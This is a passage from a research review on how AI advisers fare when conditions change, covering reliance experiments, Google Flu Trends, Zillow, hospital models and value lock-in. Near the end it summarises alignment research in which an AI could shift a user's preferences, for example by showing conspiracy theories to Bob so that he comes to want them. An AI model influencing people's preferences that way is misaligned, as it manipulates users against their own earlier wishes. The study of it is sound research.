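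In familiar cases, people with the model tended to do worse than the model alone in all three tasks. In unfamiliar cases, they occasionally did slightly better than the model alone at predicting crime. People can do worse than an adviser alone and still do better than they would without it, so these results don't show that the advice had become harmful. According to Liu and colleagues, most earlier experiments found that people with an adviser did worse than the adviser alone but better than people without one. But those experiments usually drew their test cases at random from the same data as the training cases, so they measured the advice at its best.

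Liu and colleagues also let people explore the model's reasoning by altering a case and watching the prediction change. Participants found this more useful in the crime-prediction tasks, but it did not improve their accuracy in any task. Those who used it were more likely to focus on a defendant's age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model.

These studies are several years old, and their models only classified cases. Still, people relied on the models more for unfamiliar cases in some tasks and less in others, which is evidence against any general rule about how unfamiliar cases affect reliance. Designers can't assume that people will notice on their own when cases differ from those a model was trained on.

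### Warnings, rules and silence

One remedy is for the AI adviser to warn people when a case looks unlike its training data. How much this helps depends on how common such cases are. In an invented example, the adviser is right in 90% of ordinary cases and 50% of unusual ones, while a person alone is right in 70% of each. The adviser flags 90% of the unusual cases and mistakenly flags 10% of the ordinary ones.

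| In 1,000 cases | 50 unusual cases | 200 unusual cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a warning | 140 | 260 |
| Of these, adviser right | 108 | 162 |
| Of these, person alone right | 98 | 182 |

When unusual cases are rare, two-thirds of the warnings are false alarms, and a person who rejected the advice at every warning would get 10 more cases wrong. If unusual cases became four times as common, the same person would get 20 more right. It is therefore safer to treat a warning as a reason to look at the case more closely than as an instruction to reject the advice. Frequent warnings have another drawback, since studies of hospital software have found that staff accept fewer alerts when they get many of them.

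Another remedy is to let people decide in advance where they will trust the model. Lai and colleagues tested this with 240 online workers who acted as comment moderators. The model was trained on Wikipedia discussions to recognize abusive comments. Half the participants used it on other Wikipedia comments and half on Reddit comments, where it was considerably less accurate. Even when Lai and colleagues set the model to report only comments it classified as abusive with high confidence, 42% of its reports on Reddit were wrong.

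Participants searched the comments for particular words and looked at how the model classified the comments they found. They then wrote rules, such as reporting a comment if it contains a certain word and the model classifies it as abusive. A comparison group worked without the model and wrote simpler rules, which called for reporting every comment that contained a given word.

The rules made the model's reports more accurate on both sites. On Wikipedia, people and model together also did better than people's own rules, but on Reddit they did no better than the simple rules that people wrote without the model. One reason is that a few insults on Reddit were abusive nearly every time, so it was hard to do better than reporting every comment that contained them. People who knew that the model struggled on Reddit might have done just as well without it.

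Lai and colleagues once ran a version of their model on a Reddit community, but its moderators asked them to shut the model down because it reported too many harmless comments.

The adviser can also stay silent when its advice would not help. Steyvers and Mayer assumed in their simulation that unneeded advice makes people stop listening. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on people in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, they answered, saw any advice from the AI, and could then change their answer. About half of the participants got no advice on two decisions in the middle of the experiment. They were told that the AI gave advice only when it judged its input to be beneficial. The others got advice on every decision. Everyone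 got advice on the last two decisions.

| Accepted the advice on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding some advice made self-rated experts more willing to accept later advice. Acceptance fell slightly among everyone else. Chance could explain that fall, but not the difference between the two groups' reactions. Only about a quarter of the participants counted as experts, so overall acceptance was about 64% whether or not some advice was withheld. Wolczynski and colleagues found evidence that constant advice tires experts because they have to weigh every recommendation against their own opinion. Among experts who always received advice, acceptance declined over the session even though the advice was always sound.

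The AI's silences were actually random, so the experiment shows how people react to an adviser that is sometimes silent, not whether an adviser can tell when it should be. It also does not show what happens when conditions change. Greater acceptance was an improvement here because the advice was sound. With an outdated adviser, the same effect would lead self-rated experts to follow bad advice more often, although they may be best able to recognize it.

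All three remedies work best after a change in inputs, when something about the case shows that the model may be unreliable. After a change in the relation, software that compares new cases with the training data has no basis for issuing a warning or withholding advice, and people's own rules can go out of date too. If members of a forum start using an old insult as a friendly greeting, people who follow a rule of trusting the model on comments containing that word will begin reporting friendly comments to the moderators. They would discover the problem only by reading new comments or hearing complaints.

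### Slow change and late answers

Most of these experiments are short, and in many, participants learn the right answer immediately. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), for example, reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people made ten decisions in each of three tasks and learned after each decision whether the AI had been right. In real use, an AI adviser's accuracy may decline over years, and users may never learn how a decision turned out.

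The more an adviser's accuracy falls, the sooner a user could notice. Suppose a careful user knows that an adviser used to be right 80% of the time and wants odds of 20 to 1 before concluding that it has got worse. If its accuracy has fallen to 20%, as in the chess experiment, wrong answers are four times as likely as before, and the user needs about four pieces of advice on average. If its accuracy has fallen to 70%, wrong answers are one and a half times as likely as before, and the user needs about 100 pieces of advice, which would take two years at one consultation a week.

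A small decline also does less damage per decision. The fall to 70% takes away ten correct recommendations in every 100, compared with 60 for the fall to 20%. But a careful user detects the larger fall after only two or three extra wrong recommendations, and the smaller one after about ten. A slow decline can therefore do more total harm before anyone reacts.

Late or missing feedback makes a decline harder to detect. Wolczynski and colleagues note that doctors often don't find out whether a diagnosis was right, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment turns out. For this reason, they gave their own participants no feedback. If a doctor learns the outcome in one case out of five, it takes 500 cases to collect the hundred results needed to detect the smaller decline.

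When people don't learn quickly whether they were right, the adviser's confidence may also influence their own. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence that the AI expressed, but less so when they learned immediately whether each decision was correct. Experiments that give immediate feedback may therefore make people look less influenced by the AI than they are at work. The effect would be most harmful after a change that the model doesn't detect, because the model would express the same confidence as before and its users would feel more certain than they should.

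A laboratory session is also too short for people to lose skills the way they did in Collins and colleagues' simulation. The chess players were as good at chess at the end as at the start, so they could still have gone back to choosing their own moves.

The chess players solved their puzzles alone and saw only their own results, but people at work can also learn from their colleagues' results. If 20 nurses in a hospital each use a warning system five times a day, together they see 100 warnings a day. If they share what they see and learn the outcomes quickly, they could detect the smaller decline in about a day. One nurse relying only on personal experience would need about 20 working days.

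## Advisers in use when conditions changed

Records of real systems cover what short experiments leave out, including years of use, delayed feedback and large losses. But they rarely include a comparison group, so when an adviser fails, it is usually unclear what the same people would have chosen without it.

Published cases also make failure look more common than it is, because people are less likely to write about a successful update. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 advisers fail after a change, and that people write about 80% of the failures but only 2% of the successes. About two-thirds of the published cases (40 of 59) will be failures, even though only 5% of the advisers failed.

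### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008, Google launched a service that estimated how much flu there was in the United States from people's searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but about a week late. Google's engineers took 50 million common searches and picked about 45 whose frequency had risen and fallen with the CDC's figures. A simple formula converted the frequency of those searches into an estimate for the current week. The estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures for a season the engineers had held back for testing.

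When swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, all of Google's records came from ordinary flu seasons. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, by Cook, Conrad and colleagues at Google and the CDC (2011), compared Google's flu estimates with what doctors reported. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up 48% of the search volume in the model. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than expected from earlier flu seasons. Google's estimates were therefore too low by an average of 1.4 percentage points, more than five times the average error of the previous six seasons. The relation between searches and flu had changed, so the same number of searches for pneumonia now meant more flu.

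Google released a revised model in September 2009. It used about 160 searches, mostly about flu symptoms, and its training data included the first months of the pandemic. For the first wave, the new model's estimates correlated at 0.95 with the CDC's figures, compared with 0.29 for the old model's. This is weak evidence that the new model was better, because Google had fitted it to that same wave. The second wave was a fairer test because most of it came after the revision. The new model's typical error in that wave was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the old one, so retraining helped at first.

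It did not help for long. From August 2011 to September 2013, Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. At one point in the winter of 2012–13 they were more than double the CDC's figure, and *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* notes that the estimates put that season's peak three weeks late. Alarming news coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu that winter, but it can't explain two years of overestimates.

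Google's search engine may have contributed. In 2011 the company began suggesting additional searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Someone with a cold might then have searched for flu treatments. Outsiders couldn't test this explanation properly because Google never published the full list of searches in the model. If the explanation is right, Google was altering the behaviour that its model relied on. This resembles feedback, although in true feedback the flu estimates themselves would have changed people's behaviour.

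Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014 and closed the service in 2015.

### A rule that used one number

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google's estimates with a simple rule, which predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal the latest share the CDC has published. From 2007 to 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points and Google's was 0.38.

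The CDC revises its figures for weeks after publishing them, as late reports come in, so this comparison gave the rule slightly better data than anyone had at the time. With the figures as first published, the rule's error was 0.27 points and Google's was 0.42. The rule's prediction was also available on the Friday of the week in question, a day before Google's final estimate.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues also report that Google's average error was still 0.38 when they left out the period before the 2009 revision, and infer that the revision brought no improvement. But they compared different years, whereas Cook and colleagues compared both models in the same months. The two results are compatible if the revised model worked well in the second wave and then became outdated.

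Premise 3 is that updating works only if varied data from the new conditions arrive. Google's experience supports the worry behind it, because the company had new data and skilled engineers and its revised model still went wrong within two years. New records are therefore not enough if the relation keeps changing between revisions. The simple rule's success also partly supports the premise, because the rule depended entirely on doctors continuing to send in reports. If the CDC had decided that search data made those reports unnecessary, the rule would have had no data.

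But the same success is evidence that an updating system need not do as badly as a frozen one. The rule updated every week and kept working through both the pandemic and the changes to the search engine. It needed only one current measurement of the outcome, not records of people choosing differently in similar situations. The variety in premise 3 matters more to an adviser that has to compare options than to one that only estimates a quantity.

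Katsikopoulos and colleagues, who include Gigerenzer, attribute the rule's success to its simplicity, in line with his stable-world principle. The economist Jennifer Castle argues instead, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* (2021), that the rule succeeded because it adapts to sudden shifts, as Hendry's crude forecasting devices do. Many simple rules don't adapt. Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested one that predicts each week from the same week a year earlier, and its average error was 0.73 points, worse than Google's.

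Castle adds that the rule would do badly while an epidemic is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, the latest available figure is always half the current number. The rule also can't help anyone choose a policy, because it doesn't include the effects of measures such as closing schools. In a reply to their commentators, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) proposed a second rule that accounts for the recent trend. This would help with steady growth but not with choosing a policy.

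Combining Google's estimates with CDC figures worked better than using Google's estimates alone. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) corrected Google's estimate each week with a model that also used the latest CDC figures and Google's estimates for earlier weeks. This reduced the average squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were closer to the final figures than the CDC's first release, which came out several days later. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* describes a similar model that constantly re-estimated how searches and past flu levels related to current flu. Adding the search data reduced the model's average error by 16% to 53%, compared with using past flu levels alone.

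The searches still contained useful information after Google's formula stopped converting them correctly into flu estimates. Google could have prevented most of the damage in 2012–13 by checking its estimates against the figures the CDC published every Friday.

All these evaluations assessed the estimates rather than the choices of the people who read them. Google intended the service to supplement the CDC's reports, and a health official who looked at both could have seen that Google's figures were repeatedly too high. Someone who relied on Google's figures alone might have ordered too many vaccines, but the evaluations contain no such case.

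### Zillow's home-buying program

Zillow, which runs websites where Americans look for homes, also started buying, renovating and reselling homes in 2018. An algorithm and a team of analysts set the offers, which depended on predicting what each home would sell for months later. On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the program. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them that quarter than it now expected to get. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had yet to buy.

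The market had changed quickly. Fortune (2021) reported that in the price range where Zillow seems to have been most active, home sales in May 2021 were 48% higher than a year earlier, and that this growth rate had since fallen to about 3%. The 48% partly reflects how few homes sold during the lockdowns of May 2020, and neither figure measures prices. But the slowdown suggests that buyers in the autumn were behaving differently from those in the spring data a model would have been trained on.

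Zillow blamed forecasting, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices had been far more unpredictable than the company expected. On a call with investors, the company said its forecasts had missed in both directions (Zillow Group, 2021). The average return on a home had gone from a gain of about 5.8% to an expected loss of 5% to 7%. An adviser that updates too slowly would produce this pattern, since its forecasts are too low while price growth is speeding up and too high once it slows. The company could have adjusted its models and carried on, but Barton expected more surprises of the same kind.

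The algorithm didn't set the prices alone, however. Investors are suing Zillow for misleading them, and a ruling reprinted in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026) to a Supreme Court petition summarizes their allegations. They say that by early 2021 Zillow was buying fewer homes than its rivals, so it started a program called Project Ketchup to catch up. Managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in a quarter. Zillow also cut renovation contractors' pay. Many then turned down work, and unsold homes accumulated. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

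If the claims are true, the managers' price increases could account for much of the loss. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. The $304 million reduction comes to about $31,000 per home bought. Zillow's revenue figures imply that it sold homes for about $387,000 on average, so it had overpaid by roughly 8%. An increase of 7%, the maximum, would add about $25,000 to the price of such a home, but the ruling does not give the average increase.

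Separating the algorithm's share of Zillow's losses from the managers' share would require three prices for every home: the algorithm's valuation, the price Zillow paid, and the resale price. In a hypothetical example, the algorithm values a home at $350,000, managers raise the offer to $371,000, and Zillow resells the home for $340,000. The algorithm accounts for $10,000 of the $31,000 loss and the managers for the other $21,000. This division is debatable, because the owner might have refused $350,000, and then Zillow would have lost nothing.

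The company's strategy also made accurate forecasts harder. The longer a home waits for renovation, the further ahead the algorithm has to predict. If prices typically move 1% a month in unpredictable directions, the typical error is 1.7% after three months and 2.4% after six. Owners can also decline the company's offer. Suppose the algorithm overvalues half of all homes by 5% and undervalues the other half by 5%. If only the owners of overvalued homes accept, the company overpays by 5% on every purchase, even though the algorithm's average error is zero. A company trying to double its purchases in a quarter can turn down few of these homes.

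The dispute continues. In September 2025, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue as a group. Zillow Group (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review that decision, arguing that a company should be able to defend itself by showing that its later announcements did not correct its earlier statements. In *Brief in Opposition*, the investors' lawyers, Melanson, Kathrein and colleagues (2026), reply that in August 2021 Zillow credited its growing purchases to better pricing models, and that three months later it closed the program because those models could not forecast prices. Both documents concern what Zillow told investors, and neither establishes how much of the loss came from the algorithm.

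The Zillow case is therefore weaker evidence than its reputation suggests for premise 2, that advice gets worse after a change. Conditions changed and the forecasts missed, but people apparently overrode the algorithm in ways that increased the losses, and nobody has published what experienced house buyers would have offered for the same homes.

### Hospital models in the pandemic

Many American hospitals use a program from the software company Epic that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Wong and colleagues reported how its alerts changed at 24 hospitals around the time their first COVID-19 patients arrived. Daily alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

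Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because COVID-19 can cause sepsis and the patients who remained after hospitals cancelled routine operations were sicker than usual. But staff had to handle more than twice as many alerts per patient during an emergency, and the University of Michigan's hospital turned the program off in April 2020. Switching to working without it was easy because everyone knew that conditions had changed. A new laboratory test that slightly altered one of the program's inputs would have been much harder to notice.

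Duckworth and colleagues trained a model to predict which patients at a British emergency department would need admission, using visits from before the pandemic. They scored it by the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who was admitted than to one who was not, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model scored 0.856 on other pre-pandemic visits and 0.826 on visits during the pandemic. It therefore got the order wrong in about 17 of every 100 such pairs during the pandemic, up from 14. This is a real loss in accuracy, but the model was still far better than guessing.

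A score that measures only how well a model ranks patients can miss errors in the risks it predicts. Davis and colleagues (2017) followed several models that predicted kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals over nine years. The models went on ranking patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. This would have made little difference to a doctor who used the ranking to decide whom to see first, but a doctor who ordered treatment whenever the predicted risk exceeded 10% would have treated more and more patients who didn't need it. A hospital can often correct this without a new model by adjusting the predicted risks to match recent outcomes.

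Subasri and colleagues (2025) reported a more encouraging result from a study of about 143,000 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their software compared incoming patients' data with a model's training data and retrained the model when the two differed too much. During the pandemic, the retrained model predicted deaths better than one that was never updated. Because the software did not wait for outcomes, it could react quickly, but it could also miss a change in how patients' data related to their outcomes.

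The Toronto researchers tested their models on stored records, so no doctor acted on the predictions. Their study therefore could not capture the damage Vaid and colleagues simulated, in which successful warnings distort the data for the next model. None of these studies measured how well doctors predicted without a model in the same months, when COVID-19 was new to them too.

### Permission to update

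Retraining a medical program can also require permission. In the United States, a company usually needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it significantly changes a medical device, including software that counts as one. A company that wanted to retrain its program several times a year could spend much of its time on applications, so it had a reason to leave the program unchanged.

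In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve changes to devices in advance. The agency explained the process in guidance it completed in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. A company can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce each one, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without another application, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. The updates may be automatic or manual.

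For example, a company whose program looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The plan could state how many tumours the new version must find in a separate set of test images before the company releases it. If the new version fails, hospitals keep the old one.

Such plans work best for changes a company can foresee, such as new scanners. A plan written in 2019 would probably not have mentioned a pandemic, though a general provision for retraining on recent patients might have covered part of the problem. The FDA's rules also don't cover many of the models hospitals use. Epic's sepsis program, for example, spread to hundreds of hospitals without the agency's review. Monitoring such models is largely up to the hospital.

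### Merchants who could overrule the software

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment, so their results include the comparison that the other cases lack. They worked with a retailer of replacement car parts that used software to decide which products its stores should carry. The retailer's merchants, the staff responsible for the product range, could override the software. Kesavan and Kushwaha found that these overrides reduced profit by 5.77% on average.

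Merchants' overrides of the software increased profit for products whose sales were still growing, and reduced it for mature and declining products. When a product was new, the software had few past sales to learn from, but a merchant could know which cars were becoming common and would soon need parts. For an established product, the sales records already contained most of what the merchant knew.

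Demand for declining products was changing too, yet the merchants did worse than the software on them. People's advantage apparently came from a shortage of records rather than from change itself. A gradual decline shows up in the sales data, so software can follow it. People may also be slow to give up on a product that used to sell well, although the profit figures alone can't confirm that explanation.

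The retailer could therefore let merchants override the software only for new products. This rule is easy to apply because everyone can see how long a product has been on sale. A rule for an established product whose buyers suddenly change would be harder to write, because the software's long sales history would no longer apply and merchants couldn't tell from the product's age that they should step in.

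## Whether advice narrows what people choose and value

Premise 4 is that people who rely on an adviser stop supplying the variety it needs to learn from. Research on this often conflates three claims. With navigation apps, the first claim is that the apps suggest increasingly similar routes. The second is that drivers take increasingly similar routes, which doesn't follow from the first because drivers can ignore the suggestions. The third is that so few drivers still use the other roads that nobody would notice if one became faster. Premise 4 depends on the third claim, which evidence for the other two doesn't establish.

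### How much variety is enough

Imagine a million trips on which drivers choose between a main road and an alternative. After an app becomes popular, the share who take the alternative drops from 20% to 1%. The chance that two randomly chosen drivers took different roads falls from 32% to 2%, so most measures of diversity would fall sharply. But drivers still make 10,000 trips on the alternative. The share of those trips that turn out well will typically be within half a percentage point of the road's true success rate, which is accurate enough to detect even a small improvement.

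The drop does delay detection. If an adviser needs 30 trials of an option, as in the earlier example of exploration, collecting them takes 150 decisions when 20% of people choose that option and 3,000 when 1% do. A busy app might handle 3,000 decisions in minutes, but a clinic with 500 patients a year would need six years, compared with about four months for 150. The 10,000 trials would also be too few if they were spread over 1,000 alternatives, with only ten for each.

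### A loop between users and language models

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models and their users reinforce each other's beliefs. A model learns opinions from what people write, repeats them to its users, and then learns from what those users write next. Users treat the model as an independent source, but its answers partly repeat their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The copiers in Rogers' paradox also pass around old information, but in this feedback loop people become more certain of it each time.

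In the mathematical version, N − 1 users and one AI try to estimate an unknown number from noisy observations. The AI gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Everyone becomes permanently attached to a wrong estimate if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor that multiplies the weight of old evidence each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to push this factor above 1. If the factor is 2, evidence has over a thousand times its original weight after ten round trips, and new observations hardly matter. If the factor is below 1, the repeated evidence fades and everyone eventually finds the right number.

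"Wrong" here only means not exactly right. The AI pools everyone's early observations, so if errors are independent, they would largely cancel out in a big population and the estimate could be quite accurate. The greater danger is that the number changes afterwards, because people would then barely respond to the evidence. Qiu and colleagues keep the number constant, so they don't examine this case. They also point out that people usually give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so having millions of users doesn't automatically meet the condition.

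They also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people and an authority that summarized the group's opinions and sent the summary back. On all four political and social questions they tried, opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. However, the simulated people received no new evidence from the world that could have corrected them.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts as the leaves and related ones on the same branch. Their main results concern the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

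Their measure, "lineage diversity", takes random pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest branch that contains both. Scores run on a logarithmic scale from 0, if the concepts are all identical, to 1, if they are unrelated. In a hypothetical tree of a million concepts, messages would score 0.83 if the smallest shared branch for every pair held 100,000 concepts, and 0.5 if it held 1,000.

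Qiu and colleagues then looked at three dates when the website switched to a newer GPT version. They reasoned that most other influences on diversity change smoothly, so a sudden downward turn in the diversity trend on those dates would suggest that the new version caused it. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards all three times.

Their other results are less consistent. Over the whole period, value-related diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. At one of the three switches, only one of the five other measures showed a statistically significant downturn. Among the most active 1% of users, whom they followed individually, diversity fell after the switches on all six measures, but chance could explain four of those falls, including the one on the main measure.

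Even a real downturn could have causes other than feedback. A new version may be better at certain tasks and attract people who need them done. Users may also divide their work differently between a cheap model and an expensive one. Because all the features of a new version arrive on the same day, the timing of a drop can't show whether it came from what the model had learned from recent users. Qiu and colleagues write that they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred, and suggest that AI companies run randomized experiments. A company could, for example, keep some randomly chosen users on the old version and compare them with users of the new one.

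This is tentative evidence for a claim close to the second, since it concerns what people write about rather than what they do. It is not evidence for the third. For the first claim, Qiu and colleagues cite earlier studies that found less variety in groups using language models, including one on creative ideas. They also note that studies have found conflicting results on whether recommendation systems trap people in echo chambers, and that reviews have not resolved the conflict.

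### The range of topics in science

Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026). They trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI methods and found 310,957 (0.75% of the total). A second program placed each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. The range of a batch of papers is roughly the diameter of the region it covers.

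The median range of AI papers was 4.63% smaller than that of other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Hao and colleagues also report that scientists engaged with one another 22% less in the work that followed AI papers. Yet scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Each scientist may therefore have good reason to use AI even if the field loses breadth. Similarly, employers in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model could each gain from an algorithm that made their decisions worse collectively.

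Hao and colleagues suggest that AI research gathers around topics with plenty of data because AI works best there. Most of the tools analysed data rather than recommending what to study.

The study compares AI papers with other papers, not science with AI to science without it. If scientists wrote the AI papers on top of their other work, science as a whole may cover as many topics as before, with the AI papers concentrated in one part of it. The study therefore supports the first claim, that outputs become more alike, but supports the second only if scientists gave up topics they would otherwise have chosen. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) calls the net effect on scientific creativity theoretically ambiguous, because AI may make it easier to search near existing knowledge while discouraging searches further away.

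A 4.63% smaller range is little evidence for or against the third claim. Testing that claim would require knowing how many scientists still work on topics with few data, and whether that is enough to notice when such a topic becomes promising.

### When an AI has supposedly predicted the choice

Advice might also affect people's choices without recommending anything. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested what people do when they believe an AI has predicted their behaviour. Their four experiments had 1,305 participants and used Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory.

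Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted they would take both. The contents are fixed before the participant chooses, so taking both always pays $1 more than taking only Box B. But someone who believes the AI can predict their choice may expect to find the $3 only if they leave Box A.

In an experiment with 601 people, 15.3% took only Box B, leaving a dollar behind, when told that its contents were random. When told that an AI had predicted their choice, 45% did, although the predictions weren't real. Across the first two experiments, leaving the dollar behind cost participants an average of 10.7% of their earnings if Box B was always full, and 42.9% if it was always empty.

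Predictions by human experts also have this effect. In three written scenarios, such as a job interview, 10.6% of choices were of this kind without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's. Someone who replaced an AI adviser with a human one might therefore be influenced even more.

In the last experiment, participants chose in five rounds and saw the result after each one. The AI always predicted that half of them would take both boxes and that the other half would take only Box B. Those predicted to take both boxes increasingly did so, although 30.6% of them still took only Box B in the final round. Overall, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. As in the theory of performative prediction, the predictions became more accurate because people moved towards them.

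The "narrowing" in the title refers to the futures that one person considers. Across the group, choices became more varied. Two randomly chosen participants would have chosen differently from each other about 26% of the time when the boxes' contents were random, and about half the time when an AI had supposedly predicted their choices. Choices can also become less varied when people know the prediction and it is the same for everyone, as happened in the group that increasingly took both boxes. Naito and Shirado therefore provide some evidence for the second claim when people know a shared prediction, and some evidence against it otherwise.

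### Why data on outcomes cannot supply new goals

However varied its records, an adviser may keep helping people pursue a goal they should give up. In their Skeptic essay, Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger write that people once only dreamed of abolishing slavery or letting women vote. They argue that neither would have happened if people had looked only at data from their past and present.

An adviser for sugar planters in 1780 might learn from records of harvests, prices and profits. Each new harvest would improve its estimates of how profitable a choice will be. But the planters chose profit as the goal, and harvest data can't show that they should have chosen a different one. The suffering of enslaved people would appear in the records only where it affected the harvest. The adviser could therefore make correct predictions every time and still help the planters commit a great wrong more efficiently.

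Facts can still lead people to change their goals. Testimony about conditions on slave ships helped turn British opinion against the slave trade because many people already cared about cruelty. An AI adviser would need a similarly broad concern before the same testimony could change its advice.

Language models have more to learn from, because their training text contains moral arguments as well as outcomes. Text from before 1780 would have included Quaker protests against slavery, which in Pennsylvania went back to 1688. The essay's claim is therefore too strong if "data" includes everything people have written. But many more writers took slavery for granted, and a model that gave the most common view would have done the same. Most planters would have taken it for granted without an adviser too. Advice does harm here only if it makes people slower to change their minds than they would have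 been alone.

### Preferences that the adviser can change

Goals also change within one person's life, sometimes because of the advice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes such a person as having several possible sets of preferences. The same action scores differently under each set, and the AI's actions can move the person from one set to another.

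In one of their examples, Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and an AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the trainer does the same thing three times in a row, the totals are:

| Judged by | Nudge every time | Leave her alone |
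|---|---|---|
| Her earlier, tired preferences | −300 | +30 |
| Her later, energetic preferences | +300 | −300 |
| Her preferences at each moment | +100 | +30 |

Diana's earlier preferences favour leaving her alone, and her later ones favour nudging. Nudging comes out best in the last row only because the first nudge gave her preferences that later nudges could satisfy, even though that row may look like a fair compromise.

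Many people would side with the energetic Diana. But Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same scores, in which an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want to see them, but if he does, he comes to believe them and wants more. Here most people would side with his earlier preferences. No formula that uses only the scores can give the preferred answer in both cases, so someone has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

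Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count. One uses the preferences the person would have had without the AI, which resembles the standard of unaided choice. It gives up the chance for an AI to help someone develop better preferences, as a good teacher might, and it doesn't prevent every kind of unwanted influence. Another rule allows only actions that all the person's possible selves consider at least as good as doing nothing. For both Diana and Bob, this means the AI does nothing. Each of the eight rules either makes the AI too cautious to be much use or, in some cases, rewards influence that seems wrong.

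The examples are deliberately simple and assume that the AI knows all the possible preferences. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose wishes should count.

### Following nine centuries of moral change

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a test of whether an AI can keep up with changing values across generations. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and trained two language models for each of nine centuries to represent the people of the time. They described each model's values by asking it roughly 5,100 questions and reducing its answers to 19 numbers.

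An adviser model then learns from the preferences of each century's stand-in, in chronological order. The first test, Follow, measures how close the adviser's values are to those of the current century. Predict gives extra credit for being close to the values of later centuries. In Coevolve, the stand-ins also learn from the adviser, and the score depends on how close the stand-ins' values come to those of later centuries.

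The table shows results for one common method of training models on preferences. Higher is better, but the three tests have different scales.

| How the adviser updates | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains on the current century | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Extrapolates one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Extrapolates two centuries ahead | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Plain retraining did best on the first two tests, including the one designed to reward anticipation. On the Coevolve test, extrapolating two centuries ahead did about 6% better than retraining. With a second training method, however, retraining scored 38.65 on Coevolve, and both kinds of extrapolation left the model unable to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

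The stand-ins all began as versions of Llama 3, a modern model, so the medieval ones may have kept some modern values. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-ins have a limited ability to reflect historical trends, and nearly all the text is in English. The scoring also counts any move towards later values as progress, so an adviser would get credit for anticipating a turn towards cruelty.

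More recent work examines how a personal assistant might slow changes in its user's values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people whose values affect how well they do in a changing society. People adjust their values through experience, but the assistant pulls them back towards its picture of what they valued before. In the simplest case, where conditions move steadily and all users are alike, their equations imply that

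gap with an assistant = gap without one × (1 + α/λ)

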